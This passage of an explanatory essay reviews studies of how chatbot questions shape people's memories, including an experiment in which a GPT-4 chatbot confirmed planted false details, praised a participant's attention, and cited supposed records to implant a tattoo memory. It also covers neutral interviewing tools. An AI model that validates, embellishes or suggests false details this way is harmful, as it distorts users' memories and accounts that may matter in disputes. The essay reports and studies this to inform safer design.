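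Zheng and colleagues suggest some untested remedies. A chatbot could say which requirements it has checked as well as which preferences it has followed, or ask the user to compare the answer with the requirements. It could also run extra checks on the parts of the answer that its questions covered, since users are likely to read those least critically. The last idea seems the most promising because it requires no extra effort from the user.

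### When a question plants a false memory

A chatbot's questions can also cause mistakes before it gives an answer. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. A control group then took a memory test without being questioned first. The others answered 25 yes-or-no questions before the test, five of which contained a false detail. One question was whether there was a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

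One group answered these questions in a written survey, and another answered them through a scripted chatbot that went straight on to the next question. The third group's chatbot used GPT-4 to comment on each reply. The table shows how many of the five false details people accepted, on average, in the memory test.

| | Soon after the video | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
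| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented on replies | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Misleading questions doubled the number of false memories even in a paper survey. Results from the scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey's, so the chat format had no clear effect. Comments on participants' answers did increase false memories. When one participant agreed that there was a camera, the chatbot confirmed it, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised the participant's attention to detail. Another participant wasn't sure that any of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this answer did not match its records, and the participant later reported having seen a tattoo.

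Chan and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 to confirm the false details, so the 36.4% shows that a chatbot can distort people's memories but doesn't measure how much an ordinary one usually does. Participants also believed they were talking to a police chatbot, so some may have said yes in the test because they accepted its supposed records, without remembering a tattoo.

The gap between this group and the control group narrowed over the week, from about 26 percentage points to 16, because the control group accepted more false details the second time. The memory test may have caused some of this increase, since it asked everyone about the same details. But people who had talked to the commenting chatbot were still more confident in their false memories than the control group was.

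Later work supports this. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article. A misleading summary of it increased false memories, and a conversation with a misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* notes that the study tested only immediate recall of material with no particular personal relevance to participants. People may be harder to mislead about their own lives. Milne and May, in *Investigative interviews are key to solving crimes*, report from their ongoing research that people recall events less accurately after talking to an AI that validates and elaborates on their accounts.

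A chatbot could mislead the tenant without any such instructions. The question "What did your landlord say when you told him the flat had no heating?" assumes that the tenant told him. Perhaps the tenant only said that the boiler was making a noise. If the tenant goes along with the question, they will end up saying in the email that the landlord has known about the heating for three weeks, and he may well dispute it. Piaget called such replies suggested convictions, but here the reply concerns a fact that the tenant's claim may depend on. Li and colleagues found that their interviews did not shift people's preferences overall, but they did not test whether the interviews changed people's memories.

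### Asking without suggesting

Answering questions soon after an event can also help people remember it. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025), 90 people watched a video of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, a third of them answered questions from a scripted chatbot based on English and Welsh police guidance, a third answered an interviewer in person, and the rest had no interview. In a full interview a week later, the chatbot group recalled an average of 57 correct details, the in-person group 52, and the group without an early interview 38. The number of errors did not differ significantly between the chatbot group and the group without an early interview.

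The benefit probably came from recalling the robbery while the memory was fresh. The experiment did not compare neutral questions with leading ones, but it shows that a chatbot can question people about an event without making their later accounts less accurate. Writing down the landlord's words soon after the phone call could help the tenant in the same way.

Interviews with children provide more direct evidence about wording. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, had 78 children aged six to eight watch a video and then answer questions from either ChatGPT or an untrained adult. The types of questions experts recommend, such as "Tell me what happened", drew out more correct information whether ChatGPT or an adult asked them. ChatGPT's interviews produced less false information in total, but only because it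 asked fewer questions, and the amount per question was about the same.

Instructions to the model can also help users judge their own memory. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, had 28 people write a witness statement about a robbery video with help from GPT. Some used a version that followed a standard protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses, while others used ordinary GPT. People who used the interviewing version were better at judging how clearly they remembered the robbery, as measured against what they actually recalled. But the study was small and had no group that wrote without AI, so it can't show whether either version was better than no help.

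Some newer systems are designed to use neutral wording. The interviewer in *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (2026) asks people about moments of their inner experience, one non-leading question at a time, and keeps a cautious record of what they have established. Chan and colleagues suggest warning users that a chatbot may introduce false information, but they did not test this.

The comparison of the two chatbots supports a simpler precaution: asking the next question without confirming or embellishing the last reply. But a chatbot that later summarizes the replies in a brief has to repeat them, and repeating a false detail would presumably reinforce it. It can at least leave out anything that appeared only in its questions. If the tenant answered the question about the heating with "he said he'd look into it", the brief should repeat that without adding to it, and list as unknown what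 the tenant had told him.
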